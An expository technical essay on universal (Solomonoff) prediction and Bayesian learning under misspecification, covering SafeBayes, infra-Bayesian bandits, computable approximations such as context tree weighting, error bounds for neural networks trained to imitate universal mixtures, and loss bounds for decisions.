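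The log loss guarantee does limit how many mistakes the weighted vote makes. Whenever the vote is wrong, the mixture gave the correct label a probability of at most one half and so lost at least one bit. The number of mistakes therefore cannot exceed the total log loss in bits. If the best classifier has an error rate of 1%, the vote's long-run average error rate is at most about 8%, and the construction can make it about 4%. If the best error rate is 20%, the limit is 72%, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing.

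A different rule can find the best classifier from the same data and prior. It picks the classifier that minimises

error rate on the data + √[(ln(1/weight) + ln m)/2m],

where m is the number of examples. In the example with 1,000 examples, the lucky guesser scores 0 + 0.46. If the best classifier has a prior weight of one half, it scores about 0.20 + 0.06 and wins. This rule penalises a small prior weight heavily enough that luck cannot make up for it.

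### Regression with points that are too easy

Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same problem in linear regression. In their main experiments, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four features, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/40. The Bayesian method averaged over 51 nested linear models, which used the first 0, 1, 2, ..., 50 features. Every model assumed constant noise variance. When that assumption was true, the method performed very well.

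They then made it false by tossing a fair coin for each data point. If it came up heads, all the features and the outcome were exactly zero. Otherwise, they generated the point as before, but with noise variance 1/20, which kept the overall noise variance at 1/40. The model with four features still contained the correct regression function and gave the best predictions of any single model.

The posterior moved to models with many unnecessary features, even though the zero points lay exactly on the correct regression function. Over the first 100 or so points, the average squared error was about three times that of the best model. The method eventually recovered, but this took much longer when the list went up to 100 features. This suggests that it might never recover with unlimited features, though Grünwald and van Ommen don't prove this. In a related experiment with polynomials, training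 only on the points that weren't zero restored good performance. They admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and say that whether real data have similar effects needs further study.

The total log loss stayed low throughout. For six parameters (five coefficients and a variance), the theory limits the mixture's expected regret relative to the best model to about 3 log n bits plus a constant, or about 20 bits plus a constant after 100 points. If a single linear model of this kind has an expected log loss close to the best possible, its squared error is also close to the best possible. This doesn't hold for a mixture of linear models, because the mixture is usually not a linear model.

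At a zero point, the features are all zero, so their coefficients have no effect and the models' predictions are nearly the same. Elsewhere, models with different coefficients make different predictions, so the combined forecast is more spread out. The mixture can therefore give a narrow forecast at the zero points and a wide one elsewhere, which fits the data, although each of its models assumes constant noise. Models with more features can differ more in this way. Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when a mixture has a much lower log loss than its best component. Here, the low log loss came from combining models that were poor individually, and the average of their predictions was a poor estimate of the outcome.

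### Lowering the learning rate

One repair is to make the posterior respond less strongly to the data. The generalised posterior weight of a model is proportional to

prior weight × (probability of the data under the model)^η,

where η is the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the weights never change. For the coins with biases 0.8 and 0.2, ten more ones than zeros give ordinary odds of about a million to one. With η = 0.1, the odds are 4 to 1, and the predicted probability of another 1 is 0.68 instead of 0.8.

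The right value of η depends on the unknown source, so Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, learns it from the data. It chooses the η that minimises the expected log loss of a single model drawn at random from the posterior. Minimising the mixture's log loss doesn't work, because that loss is already low at η = 1. If the two coins have equal weights, the mixture predicts one half and has a log loss of one bit per fair toss, while a randomly drawn coin averages 1.32 bits. SafeBayes therefore favours posteriors concentrated on models that predict well individually.

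In the main experiments, SafeBayes chose among 25 learning rates between 1 and 2^−8. It was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct and much better when the model was wrong. With half the points at zero, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy, which is reasonable because those points contain little information.

A lower learning rate weakens the regret guarantee. For η between 0 and 1, the average of the components' probabilities raised to the power η is at most their average probability raised to the power η. Applying this at every step shows that the mixture's regret relative to a component with prior weight w is at most

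(1/η) log(1/w).

With η = 0.4, the bound is 2.5 times as large as for ordinary Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend SafeBayes for squared error and for judging one's own accuracy, but say ordinary Bayes is fine for log loss. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites work on two other kinds of repair, coarsening and alternatives to the KL divergence.

### What a universal class fixes, and what returns when it is truncated

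The sources in all these examples are computable if their noise variances and error rates are. M's mixture therefore contains the fair coin, the process with easy and hard examples, and (once the outcomes are rounded to finitely many digits) the regression source. In each case M's probabilities converge to those of the true source, so the posterior cannot keep favoring bad models.

A forecaster's protection from lucky guessers depends on the size of the model class, not on the universal weights. Hutter's bound on K(k), the complexity of the number k, is about log k + 2 log log k. A universal prior over the classifiers in Grünwald and Langford's list would therefore decrease only slightly faster than 1/k. That is slow enough for their proof to apply, so universal weights don't protect a forecaster who uses a narrow class of models.

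When the source is incomputable, it helps that the average of two hypotheses in M's class is also in the class. A program can flip a coin to choose between the two hypotheses' programs, which makes it only slightly longer. Levin's class of semimeasures also contains M itself. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, harmful misspecification arises only if the mixture is very different from every member of the class, which cannot happen here. However, Grünwald and Langford warn that the mixture closest to the truth in KL divergence may classify worse than the best single classifier. Low log loss on an incomputable source therefore doesn't guarantee that M is also the best choice for other tasks.

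For some model classes, no prior works. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes a class where every Bayesian mixture has regret that grows linearly in n on some source, although another predictor does better. Such a class must be uncountable, because a countable class allows a mixture with positive weight on every member, and that mixture has bounded regret relative to each. M's class is countable, so M avoids this problem.

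Any version of M that a computer can run must leave out most programs, such as those that are longer than L bits or take too long. If the true source is among them, the earlier problems can return. Suppose the truncated class contains about 2^L of Grünwald and Langford's guessers but not the process that generates the data. Some guesser will probably be right every time until about L hard examples have appeared. If L is a million and 60% of examples are hard, that takes about 1.7 million examples. A finite class eventually recovers if one member is the best, but enlarging the class without including the true source can delay the recovery. The regret bound still holds relative to every program in the truncated class, so the delay matters mainly to forecasters who need something other than low log loss.

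### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can leave some things unspecified. A hypothesis can be a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. For example, "each even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it" is the set of all distributions under which this rule always holds, whatever the odd-numbered symbols are. The set includes distributions in which the odd-numbered symbols come from an incomputable source.

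An agent with such a hypothesis judges each option by its lower expectation, the smallest expected reward under any distribution in the set. Suppose a gambler can bet one unit at even odds on each symbol. Any bet on an odd symbol loses in the worst case, so she bets only on even symbols. She is sure to win one unit on each of those, so the hypothesis guarantees her an average of half a unit per symbol. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that the full theory is more general than credal sets because its basic objects, a-measures, combine a probability part with an offset term.

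The guarantees are easiest to state for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one she chose. She must learn which credal set is correct. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) defines her regret relative to the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is what she could have guaranteed if she had known the correct set from the start, but not which distributions in it would produce the results. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves regret bounds of this kind. In one special case, the bound after N rounds is of order D²√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the dimension of the problem. The average regret per round therefore tends to zero.

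For passive prediction under log loss, M provides a similar guarantee. The best worst-case predictor for the repetition rule gives each odd-numbered symbol a probability of one half and is certain about each even-numbered symbol. A short program can compute this predictor, so M loses at most half a bit per symbol, plus a constant, on every sequence that obeys the rule. The same argument works for any credal set whose best worst-case predictor is computable. Credal sets add more when the learner must act and sees only the results of her own choices, because M's regret bound doesn't cover that situation.

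The main drawback is a weaker standard of success. If three-quarters of the odd symbols are 1s, the gambler could win another half unit on each of them, on average, by betting on 1. The infra-Bayesian guarantee doesn't include this gain unless another of her hypotheses describes the odd symbols more precisely. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* acknowledges that the worst-case value is an easier target than the one used in other theories of online learning, the best hypothesis in hindsight. The true source must also belong to one of the sets, although this is a weaker assumption than having its exact distribution on a list.

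The bounds may also be looser than necessary. In the special case where the bound is of order D²√N, another method achieves order D√N. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* leaves open when its algorithm, or any other with low regret, can run efficiently.

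## Replacing the incomputable predictor with one that can be run

M's guarantee covers every computable predictor, but no computer can produce M's predictions. Any substitute that can be run gives up part of the guarantee. A mixture limited to short, fast programs still predicts nearly as well as each program it includes. A neural network trained to imitate a mixture can need much less compute, but it may predict very badly on sources that were rare in its training data.

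### Putnam's diagonal argument

In his 1963 argument against Carnap, as Sterkenburg presents it, Putnam required a formal rule of inductive reasoning to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern, but no rule can do both.

For any computable predictor p, there is a program that always writes a symbol to which p gives probability at most one half, choosing 0 if there is a tie. On the resulting diagonal sequence, p loses at least one bit per symbol.

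The diagonal sequence can be very simple. The KT estimator starts with a probability of 1/2 for each symbol, so the program writes a 0. KT then gives a 1 a probability of 1/4, so the program writes a 1. After one symbol of each kind, KT is back at 1/2 and the program writes another 0. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A forecaster can repair this failure by mixing KT with the rule "alternate, starting with 0", but the mixture is also computable, so it has its own diagonal sequence.

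The argument also shows how complex a good predictor has to be. Together, p and a routine of fixed length c generate p's diagonal sequence, so the sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c. A predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence of complexity up to k must therefore have complexity at least k − c. M loses at most K(p) + c bits in total on p's diagonal sequence, so after n symbols p has lost at least n − K(p) − c bits more than M.

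### Predictions that settle at an unknown time

A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs. M's probability that the next symbol is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and estimates of this ratio can rise or fall as more programs are run. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 0.03 to M(x1) and 0.04 to M(x), which gives an estimate of 0.75. If the computer then finds a program that prints x0 and contributes 0.06 to M(x), the estimate falls to 0.03/0.10 = 0.3. Later discoveries may raise it again. The estimates converge to the right value, but the computer can never be sure that they are close to it. Mathematicians call such quantities limit-computable.

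Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. If one could, another program could use it to write ones until the lower estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeded one half, then write a 0 and start again. It would never write ones forever, because M's probability of another 1 approaches one as a run of ones continues. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give a probability of more than one half to the wrong symbol at infinitely many steps. This contradicts M's convergence on computable sequences.

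No limit-computable predictor is universal among all limit-computable predictors either. Putnam's argument still works if the program that writes the diagonal sequence can consult a halting oracle. A forecaster with a deadline also has to stop the computation. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and some diagonal sequence defeats it.

Since M's predictions are only limit-computable, a simpler mixture might do just as well. Wyeth's August 2026 post, *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, describes a limit-computable mixture that includes proper measures but no semimeasures. No program can decide which machines compute measures, so the algorithm turns every machine into one that does.

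At each stage, the algorithm runs a machine for a limited number of steps and collects the intervals the machine gives for the probabilities of finite sequences. It stops collecting if these intervals break the rules for a measure. It then uses a fixed rule to choose a measure that fits the intervals collected so far. If the machine computes a measure, the intervals converge to that measure. Otherwise, the list of intervals stops growing at some stage, and the algorithm settles on a measure that fits it. Every machine therefore contributes a computable measure in the limit, and the mixture has the usual regret bound relative to each one.

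Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured that a mixture of all the computable measures would not be limit-computable. Wyeth, who worked out the algorithm with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter, warns that nobody has peer-reviewed the proof and that there is a small chance it contains errors. If the proof is correct, it weakens the case for M as the natural universal predictor, because the new mixture is a proper measure and its predictions are just as computable as M's. The two are not interchangeable, since on some infinite sequences the difference between their total losses has no limit. Both are computable only in the limit, so neither can guarantee an accurate prediction by a given time.

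### Neth's dilemma

Critics of M complain that its reference machine is arbitrary and that it is incomputable. Defenders usually answer the first complaint by saying that all universal predictors converge to the same predictions, with probability 1, if the source is computable. They usually answer the second by saying that we can use computable approximations. Sterkenburg describes a dilemma, due to the philosopher Sven Neth, for anyone who gives both answers. Two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions, so someone who relies on approximation can no longer use convergence to argue that the choice of machine doesn't matter.

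The convergence of universal predictors follows from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If one forecaster gives positive probability to every event that a second does, the second is certain that their predictions will eventually agree. Universal predictors meet this condition because each dominates the other. Computable approximations may fail to meet it, because each gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, while another may give that sequence positive probability.

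For example, suppose one forecaster uses the KT estimator and another uses an equal mixture of KT and the rule "alternate, starting with 0". If the symbols do alternate, then after both have seen the same ten symbols, the second forecaster gives the right next symbol a probability of more than 99.9%, while KT stays close to one half forever. The second forecaster gave the alternating sequence a probability of one half at the start, so she initially believed there was at least an even chance that the two of them would never agree.

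In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) characterise two standard definitions of a random sequence in terms of whether computable forecasters observing the sequence come to agree about events a finite number of steps ahead.

A defender of M could accept only approximations that agree with one another on which events have zero probability. But these approximations would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences, and M was meant to rule out none. She could also say that M is her real prior and the approximation is only a calculating tool, but this is hard to maintain for a machine whose predictions depend entirely on the approximation.

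The dilemma is a good objection to the claim that approximations inherit M's objectivity. It matters less to someone who wants a base method, because the regret bound for mixtures does not depend on convergence. A forecaster who can't choose between two approximations can give each a weight of one half and lose at most one bit more than the better of them.

### Bounding program length and running time

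The simplest substitute for M is a mixture over a limited set of programs. The set contains every program of at most L bits that reads the past and returns a probability for the next symbol. Each program has T steps to make each prediction, and if it takes too long or returns something invalid, its prediction defaults to one half. Each program therefore defines a computable predictor. Its weight is 2^−length, and any leftover weight goes to the fair coin.

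By the usual domination argument, this mixture's regret relative to any predictor P within the bounds is at most the length of the shortest program that computes each of P's predictions within T steps. This holds on every sequence, so it requires no assumption about the source. That length can be greater than K(P), because a short program for P may rely on a very long search, and a version that meets the time limit may have to store the results in a table.

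Putnam's argument doesn't contradict this guarantee. The mixture has a diagonal sequence, but no program within the bounds can predict it well. Predicting it requires simulating the whole mixture, which can take about 2^L × T steps per symbol.

That running time is the main problem. No program on the list is the beginning of another, so there are at most 2^L programs. Suppose a computer performs 10^18 steps per second and T is a million. A prediction then takes about a thousandth of a second with L = 30, but about 40 billion years with L = 100. A program of 100 bits is only about a dozen characters long, so complete enumeration is infeasible for most models people would want to include.

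Fixed bounds also permanently exclude slower programs, even useful ones. The online post *Subsequence Induction (draft)* describes a runnable algorithm with a more flexible guarantee, using sleeping experts. A machine counts as awake for a question if it answers within the time limit, and asleep otherwise. On the questions a machine answers in time, the algorithm's total log loss exceeds the machine's by at most a constant. The constant again depends on the machine, so the guarantee is weak for machines that answer only a few questions. M's regret bound provides no comparable guarantee for selected symbols, even though M has unlimited computing power.

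### Context tree weighting

Some much larger mixtures take little computation because their components share most of their calculations. The best-known example is context tree weighting (CTW), which Willems and colleagues introduced in 1995. Each component predicts the next symbol from the last few symbols, called the context, and the useful length of the context may vary. For example, a component might use only the last symbol if it was a 1, but the last two if it was a 0. This gives three contexts, each with its own unknown probability of a 1.

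CTW builds a tree of all contexts up to some maximum length D. The root is the empty context, and each branch adds one earlier symbol. Every context s has a KT estimator that sees only the symbols that followed s. CTW then calculates

W(s) = ½ KT(s) + ½ W(0s) W(1s),

starting from the longest contexts, where W(s) is simply KT(s). KT(s) is the probability that the estimator gives to the symbols that followed s. The first term treats all of those symbols as flips of one coin, and the second splits them according to the symbol before s. The value at the root is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

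Suppose D is 1 and the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, preceded by a 0. A single KT estimator gives this sequence a probability of 0.00107. The alternative is to use one estimator for the symbols after a 0 and another for the symbols after a 1. Each gives its four identical symbols a probability of 0.273, and the product is 0.0748. CTW averages 0.00107 and 0.0748 to get 0.0379, a total loss of 4.7 bits. The single estimator loses 9.9 bits and a fair-coin predictor loses 8.

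Multiplying out the formula for a larger D gives a sum over every possible tree of contexts. With D = 24 there are more than 2^9,800,000 trees. But a new symbol affects only the 25 contexts that match the current past, so CTW updates 25 values per symbol. The formula includes a factor of one half for every decision to stop or split, and a tree with m contexts requires at most 2m − 1 such decisions. CTW's regret relative to any predictor that uses m contexts, with a fixed probability for each, is therefore at most

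(2m − 1) + m + (m/2) log(n/m)

bits on every sequence of n symbols, provided that n is at least m. The first term is the cost of finding the tree. The other two are the cost of estimating m probabilities with KT. For the component with three contexts, the bound is 20.6 bits after 1,000 symbols and 35.5 after a million.

CTW cannot detect patterns that short contexts don't reveal. For example, a short program prints the binary digits of π, so M's total loss on them is bounded. But as far as anyone knows, the last 24 digits don't help predict the next one, so CTW should lose about one bit per digit.

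### Training a network to imitate the mixture

Another approach is to let a neural network learn the mixture's predictions from examples. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues fed random bits to a universal machine, stopped each program after a limited number of steps, and recorded what it had printed. They then trained networks to predict the next symbol in these outputs. Since the mixture has the lowest average log loss on data drawn from it, a network that reached the minimum would make the same predictions as the mixture. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only by reading it.

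Most random programs print nothing interesting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also considered drawing programs from other distributions. In the small programming language they used for their experiments, this raised the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They prove that the resulting prior is still universal under mild conditions, such as every finite program having a positive probability. In effect, the new distribution changes the reference machine.

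The theory assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds the right parameters, which Grau-Moya and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Li and Teng studied what remains of the guarantee when the network only comes close. Let ξ be the exact mixture and ρ the network. Their measure of closeness is the approximation gap

η = D(ξ‖ρ),

the network's expected extra log loss, summed over the whole sequence, when the data are drawn from ξ. A gap of 0.01 means that the network loses a hundredth of a bit more than the mixture in total, on average. (Their paper is a preprint, and they say that they used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked and revised.)

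Now suppose that the data come from one particular source μ with prior weight w, and measure error by the expected squared distance between the predictions and μ's probabilities, summed over all steps. For the exact mixture, this total is at most ln 2 times log(1/w). To bound it for the network, start from the fact that ξ gives every past at least w times the probability that μ does. A past on which ρ differs from ξ can therefore be at most 1/w times as probable under μ as under ξ. The total squared distance between ξ and ρ is at most η ln 2 when the data come from ξ, so it is at most (η/w) ln 2 when they come from μ. Combining the distance from μ to ξ with the distance from ξ to ρ gives

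total error ≤ ln 2 × [√log(1/w) + √(η/w)]²,

which is of order log(1/w) + η/w.

The second term grows much faster than the first as w shrinks. With η = 0.01, it is already larger when w = 2^−10. For a universal prior, w is about 2^−K(μ), so the second term is about η·2^K(μ). To keep it below 1 for a source of complexity 100, η must be less than 2^−100. A small gap therefore guarantees very little about an individual source unless that source is extremely simple.

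### Spoiling 10,485 predictions for a hundredth of a bit

Li and Teng also prove that the η/w term is unavoidable, using a network that makes its mistakes where they hardly affect the average. Suppose a source always prints the same infinite sequence z, which begins with a string y. If the mixture gives y a probability of 2^−20 and the source's prior weight is also about 2^−20, the mixture puts nearly all its posterior weight on that source once y has appeared.

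Let ρ copy the mixture everywhere except at the next N steps along z after y, where it gives each symbol a probability of one half. Replacing a prediction with one half adds at most one bit of expected loss at that step. When the data come from the mixture, the probability of reaching each of these steps is at most 2^−20, so the gap is at most N × 2^−20. With η = 0.01, N can be 10,485, which is 0.01 × 2^20 rounded down.

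If z is the true sequence, ρ reaches all of these steps. Each spoiled prediction has a squared error of 1/2, so the 10,485 predictions have a total error of about 5,242, compared with at most 13.9 for the exact mixture. The general bound on the network's total error is about 7,900, so the construction comes fairly close to the worst case.

For a universal prior, Li and Teng find infinitely many sources for which this can happen. Each one prints m ones, a 0, a string of m symbols with no short description, and then zeros forever. The number of opening ones gives the length of the patternless string, so the part before the endless zeros is never a prefix of the corresponding part from another source. Li and Teng use this to show that the mixture's probability for that part is at most a constant times the source's own weight. The exact mixture would soon predict the zeros, but an approximation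 with a tiny gap can keep guessing for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the source's complexity.

Real networks may not make mistakes in this pattern, but training barely penalizes them for it. Correcting all 10,485 predictions would lower the average loss by at most a hundredth of a bit.

### Averages over the training prior

The same gap adds little error on average if sources are drawn with the training weights. Li and Teng prove that the network's expected total error then exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, or about 0.007 for η = 0.01. The source in the example has an extra error of about 5,242, but its weight is 2^−20, so it contributes 0.005 to the average.

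The proof uses the fact that the mean squared distance from a set of points to any other point equals the mean squared distance to their average plus the squared distance from that average to the other point. At every step, the sources' probabilities are the points and the mixture's prediction is their average, weighted by the posterior. The network's average error therefore equals the mixture's average error plus the network's error relative to the mixture. Averaging the bound for individual sources wouldn't give this result, because each of the infinitely many sources would contribute w × η/w = η, making the total infinite.

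Expected log loss splits up in the same way, but Hellinger error does not. Suppose a sequence is all ones with probability 3/4 and all zeros with probability 1/4, so that only the first prediction matters. The mixture assigns probability 3/4 to a first 1, but the average Hellinger error is lowest at 9/10. Lowering the prediction slightly below 3/4 therefore raises the average Hellinger error by order √η, which is much larger than η when η is small.

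### When the training prior is wrong

A network may also face a different mix of sources from the one in its training data. Suppose that no source's weight in use is more than C times its weight in training. Li and Teng prove that, compared with an exact mixture that has the right weights, the network's average excess error is at most

ln 2 × [√log C + √(Cη)]²,

which is of order log C + Cη. With C = 16 and η = 0.001, this is 3.1. Most of that comes from the wrong prior, since the exact mixture with the training weights could already have an excess of 2.8.

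| Largest ratio C of weight in use to weight in training | Excess error of the exact training mixture, at most | Excess error of a network with η = 0.001, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 1,024 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| 2^20 | 13.9 | 941 |

If an exact predictor gives too little weight to the truth, it only learns more slowly. For an approximate predictor, the approximation error becomes a larger problem than the small weight once C is much greater than 1/η.

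This makes the choice of reference machine more important than it is for M. If two machines' complexities differ by at most c bits, then C can be as large as 4^c, with one factor of 2^c from the program lengths and another from the sums that normalise the weights. The excess error is then of order c + 4^c η. A difference of only 10 bits gives the last row of the table, and with a difference of 100 bits, η would have to be below 2^−200 to keep the second term under 1. The invariance theorem therefore guarantees little for a network trained on data from one machine and used on tasks that are simple only on another.

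The remedy is to change the training data. Suppose a developer cares about a family of tasks whose total weight in the original mix is 2^−20, and reserves a share λ of the training data for it. Each task in the family then has a weight in use at most 1/λ times its weight in training, so the average excess error on the family is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. If λ is 1/16 and η is 0.001, the bound falls from 941 to 3.1. As with the hedged mixture, the change adds little error on the original mix of tasks, where the average excess error is at most about 0.08.

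This assumes that the network reaches the same gap on the new mix of data. Li and Teng apply the same calculation to fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing network on new tasks and replays some of the original data to preserve its performance on the old ones. A larger λ improves the guarantee for the new tasks but weakens it for the old ones. The result also supports Grau-Moya and colleagues' suggestion to combine data from universal machines with real data.

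### Finite training data and other training objectives

A developer has only finitely many training sequences, so even perfect training on them can leave a gap. Li and Teng show that the gap is very likely to be small if the network can represent the mixture well, training succeeds and there are enough sequences. But the expected gap can still be infinite. Suppose the source is one flip of a fair coin and there are only two candidate models, "always 0" and "1 with probability 1/4". With probability 2^−m, all m training flips are zeros and training selects "always 0", which has infinite log loss when a 1 occurs. The expected gap is therefore infinite for any m, because this probability is never zero.

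Squared error cannot be infinite over a fixed number of steps, so Li and Teng use it to bound the expected excess. The bound consists of the error from the network's limited capacity, the error from imperfect training, and a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. But in their proof, the rate at which the last term shrinks depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every binary sequence of length 256 is possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^−256, and the proof requires something like 2^512 training sequences to make the last term small. Networks may learn much faster than this, but the theorem doesn't explain why they would.

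Li and Teng also suggest two ways to protect rare sources during training. One is for the developer to label the training sequences by category and minimise the largest gap in any category instead of the average gap. The average excess error within a category is then at most ln 2 times that category's gap, however rare the category is. The network needs no labels when it is used.

Without labels, she can minimise the average of the squared log loss, or of a higher power, so that large losses on rare sequences count for more. With the square, the η/w term becomes √(η/w), which for η = 0.01 and w = 2^−20 is about 102 instead of 10,486. The comparison is rough, because η now measures the gap in a different objective, and the new bound has an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

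### What trained networks have done

The clearest experimental test uses data for which the exact mixture is computable. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated sequences from random context trees up to 24 symbols deep, so CTW was the optimal predictor. They compared several kinds of network, in different sizes, on 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols. Larger networks did better, and the largest LSTMs and Transformers (two standard designs for processing sequences) had about the same average regret as CTW. The LSTMs also predicted well on sequences of 1,024 symbols.

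This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce something very close to a Bayesian mixture. But the result is an average over test sequences from the same distribution as the training data. Li and Teng's theorem implies that a small gap does little harm under exactly these conditions. The average gap could be small even if predictions on rare trees were bad.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also report that large Transformers trained on data from universal machines did well on other tasks, which suggests they had learned reusable patterns. Measuring how close those networks came to M is much harder, because no one can compute M's predictions. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and Wenliang, 2026), a later review by some of the same researchers, treats this kind of training as learning to compress data. According to Li and Teng, the review describes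 imperfect training and limited network capacity as an important open problem for the theory.

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, trained small Transformers to compress several types of data. The networks could do well on multiple types at once, but they generally did poorly on types missing from their training. They were trained on ordinary data, not on data generated by universal machines, so the result doesn't contradict Grau-Moya and colleagues. It is consistent with Li and Teng's bound, which becomes useless when a family of sources has almost no weight in training.

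*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects to treating good compression as evidence that a network approximates Solomonoff's predictor. A network can reach a low log loss by learning statistical regularities, so a low loss doesn't show that it weights programs by 2^−length over a universal set. The rare-prefix example supports the objection even for a network trained on exactly the right data, because the network can make thousands of bad predictions with only a tiny gap in average loss.

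## Using the predictions to make decisions

Repeated betting converts log loss into money. Two gamblers start with equal sums, and in every round each divides all her money between the two possible symbols at fair odds, so that money on the right symbol doubles and the rest is lost. If one gambler divides her money according to the probabilities of a predictor P, she has 2^n P(x) times her starting sum after n rounds. If the other bets by the universal predictor M, her wealth is M(x)/P(x) times the first gambler's, which is 2 to the power of minus M's regret. With 20 bits of regret, she has about a millionth of her rival's money.

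The universal gambler may still do well. Suppose the rival's predictor saves 0.1 bits per round compared with guessing. After 200 rounds, the rival has about a million times her starting sum, while the universal gambler is only sure to have her own money back. After 1,000 rounds, the rival has multiplied her money by 2^100 and the universal gambler has multiplied hers by at least 2^80. Their average growth rates then differ by at most 0.02 bits per round, but the rival may still be about a million times richer. This 20-bit gap matters little if the gambler cares about her growth rate, but a lot if she cares about her share of the money.

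Suppose a gambler with $1,000 and a hedge weight of 1/16 gives $937.50 to a manager who bets by P and $62.50 to one who bets by M, and never moves money between them. Their combined wealth equals what she would have if she bet by the hedged mixture herself. The regret bound holds because one manager's losses cannot reduce the other's money.

### Bounds for other kinds of loss

In most decisions, people can't divide their wealth among all the outcomes. Hutter gives the example of someone who has to choose between an umbrella and sunglasses.

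| Loss | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0.0 | 1.0 |

She minimises her expected loss by taking the umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 1/8. Suppose the true probability is 10% but she believes it is 15%. She takes the umbrella, and her true expected loss is 0.12 instead of the 0.10 it would be without it. A wrong probability does harm only if it changes her choice, and a small error can change her choice only when the two options have nearly equal expected losses.

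If a forecaster chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under her own probabilities, it can be worse than the truly best action only to the extent that her probabilities differ from the true ones. If losses lie between 0 and 1, her extra expected loss at each step is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. That sum is at most √(2d), where d is the KL divergence at that step in natural units. Over n steps, her total extra expected loss is at most √(2nb), where b = K(μ) ln 2 and K(μ) is the complexity in bits of the true source μ. With a source of complexity 100 and a million decisions, the total is at most 11,774, or about 0.012 per decision.

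Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, credits this bound to Merhav and Feder and proves another, which is tighter when good decisions are possible. If L is the expected total loss of someone who knows μ, then

extra loss of the universal forecaster ≤ 2b + 2√(Lb).

The same formula also applies to counting errors, where a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right guess has a loss of 0. The table gives the bound for a source of complexity 100.

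| Expected errors of someone who knows the source | Extra errors, at most | Extra errors as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 665 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 5,404 | 5.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 16,790 | 1.7% |

If the source is deterministic, the informed forecaster makes no errors and the universal one makes at most 100. In the earlier paper *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter describes the universal scheme as optimal apart from square-root corrections.

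The square root comes from steps where the probability of a 1 is close to one half. Hutter shows that it is unavoidable by constructing a class of sources that toss a slightly biased coin at every step. The direction of each bias is unrelated to the past, so a forecaster who doesn't already know the directions cannot learn them. If the probability of a 1 always differs from one half by more than a quarter, the number of extra errors is at most 16b, or 1,109 in the example, however long the sequence is.

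A gambler with a fixed stake may need a long time to profit. In another of Hutter's examples, a dealer throws one of two dice, chosen by a hidden rule such as whether the next digit of π is 7. One die has two black faces and four white, and the other has four black and two white. Each bet on a colour costs $3 and returns $5 if it is right. Someone who knew the rule would make an average of 33 cents per round. A universal gambler is sure to have a positive expected total profit after about 229 rounds for each bit of the source's complexity, or nearly 4,600 rounds for a 20-bit source. The number is so large because the advantage per round is small compared with the random wins and losses.

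Hutter's general loss bound assumes that the true source is in the model class, losses are bounded, and actions don't influence what happens next. We can relax the first assumption, because the proof only needs the divergence D(μ‖M) to be small. For a coin with an incomputable bias, this divergence grows so slowly that the average extra loss still tends to zero. But the proof still assumes that the sequence is drawn from some source, whereas the log loss guarantee holds on every sequence. If each bit is the one to which M assigns the lower probability, always guessing the bit with the higher probability is wrong every time, even though one of the strategies "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time.

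The stakes may also depend on only some of the symbols. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether rescaled M's total error is bounded on the symbols fixed by a computable rule. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that it is unbounded for some computable rules. A gambler who uses M to bet only on those symbols can therefore fall behind by an unlimited factor compared with someone who knows the rule. If she only has to name the likelier symbol, she makes finitely many mistakes, because the probability assigned to the wrong symbol tends to zero.

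### When one error costs everything

A limit on the number of errors does not limit the harm each one does. This objection came up in an online discussion of how little a person has to assume to trust induction. One side held that almost any starting weight on a universal prior would be enough, because ordered data would soon make it dominant. An opponent imagined someone who gives 99% of the weight to "the sun rises every day until day X" and 1% to Solomonoff's prior. The first hypothesis makes the same predictions as "the sun rises every day" until day X, so no evidence before then can count against it relative to that alternative.

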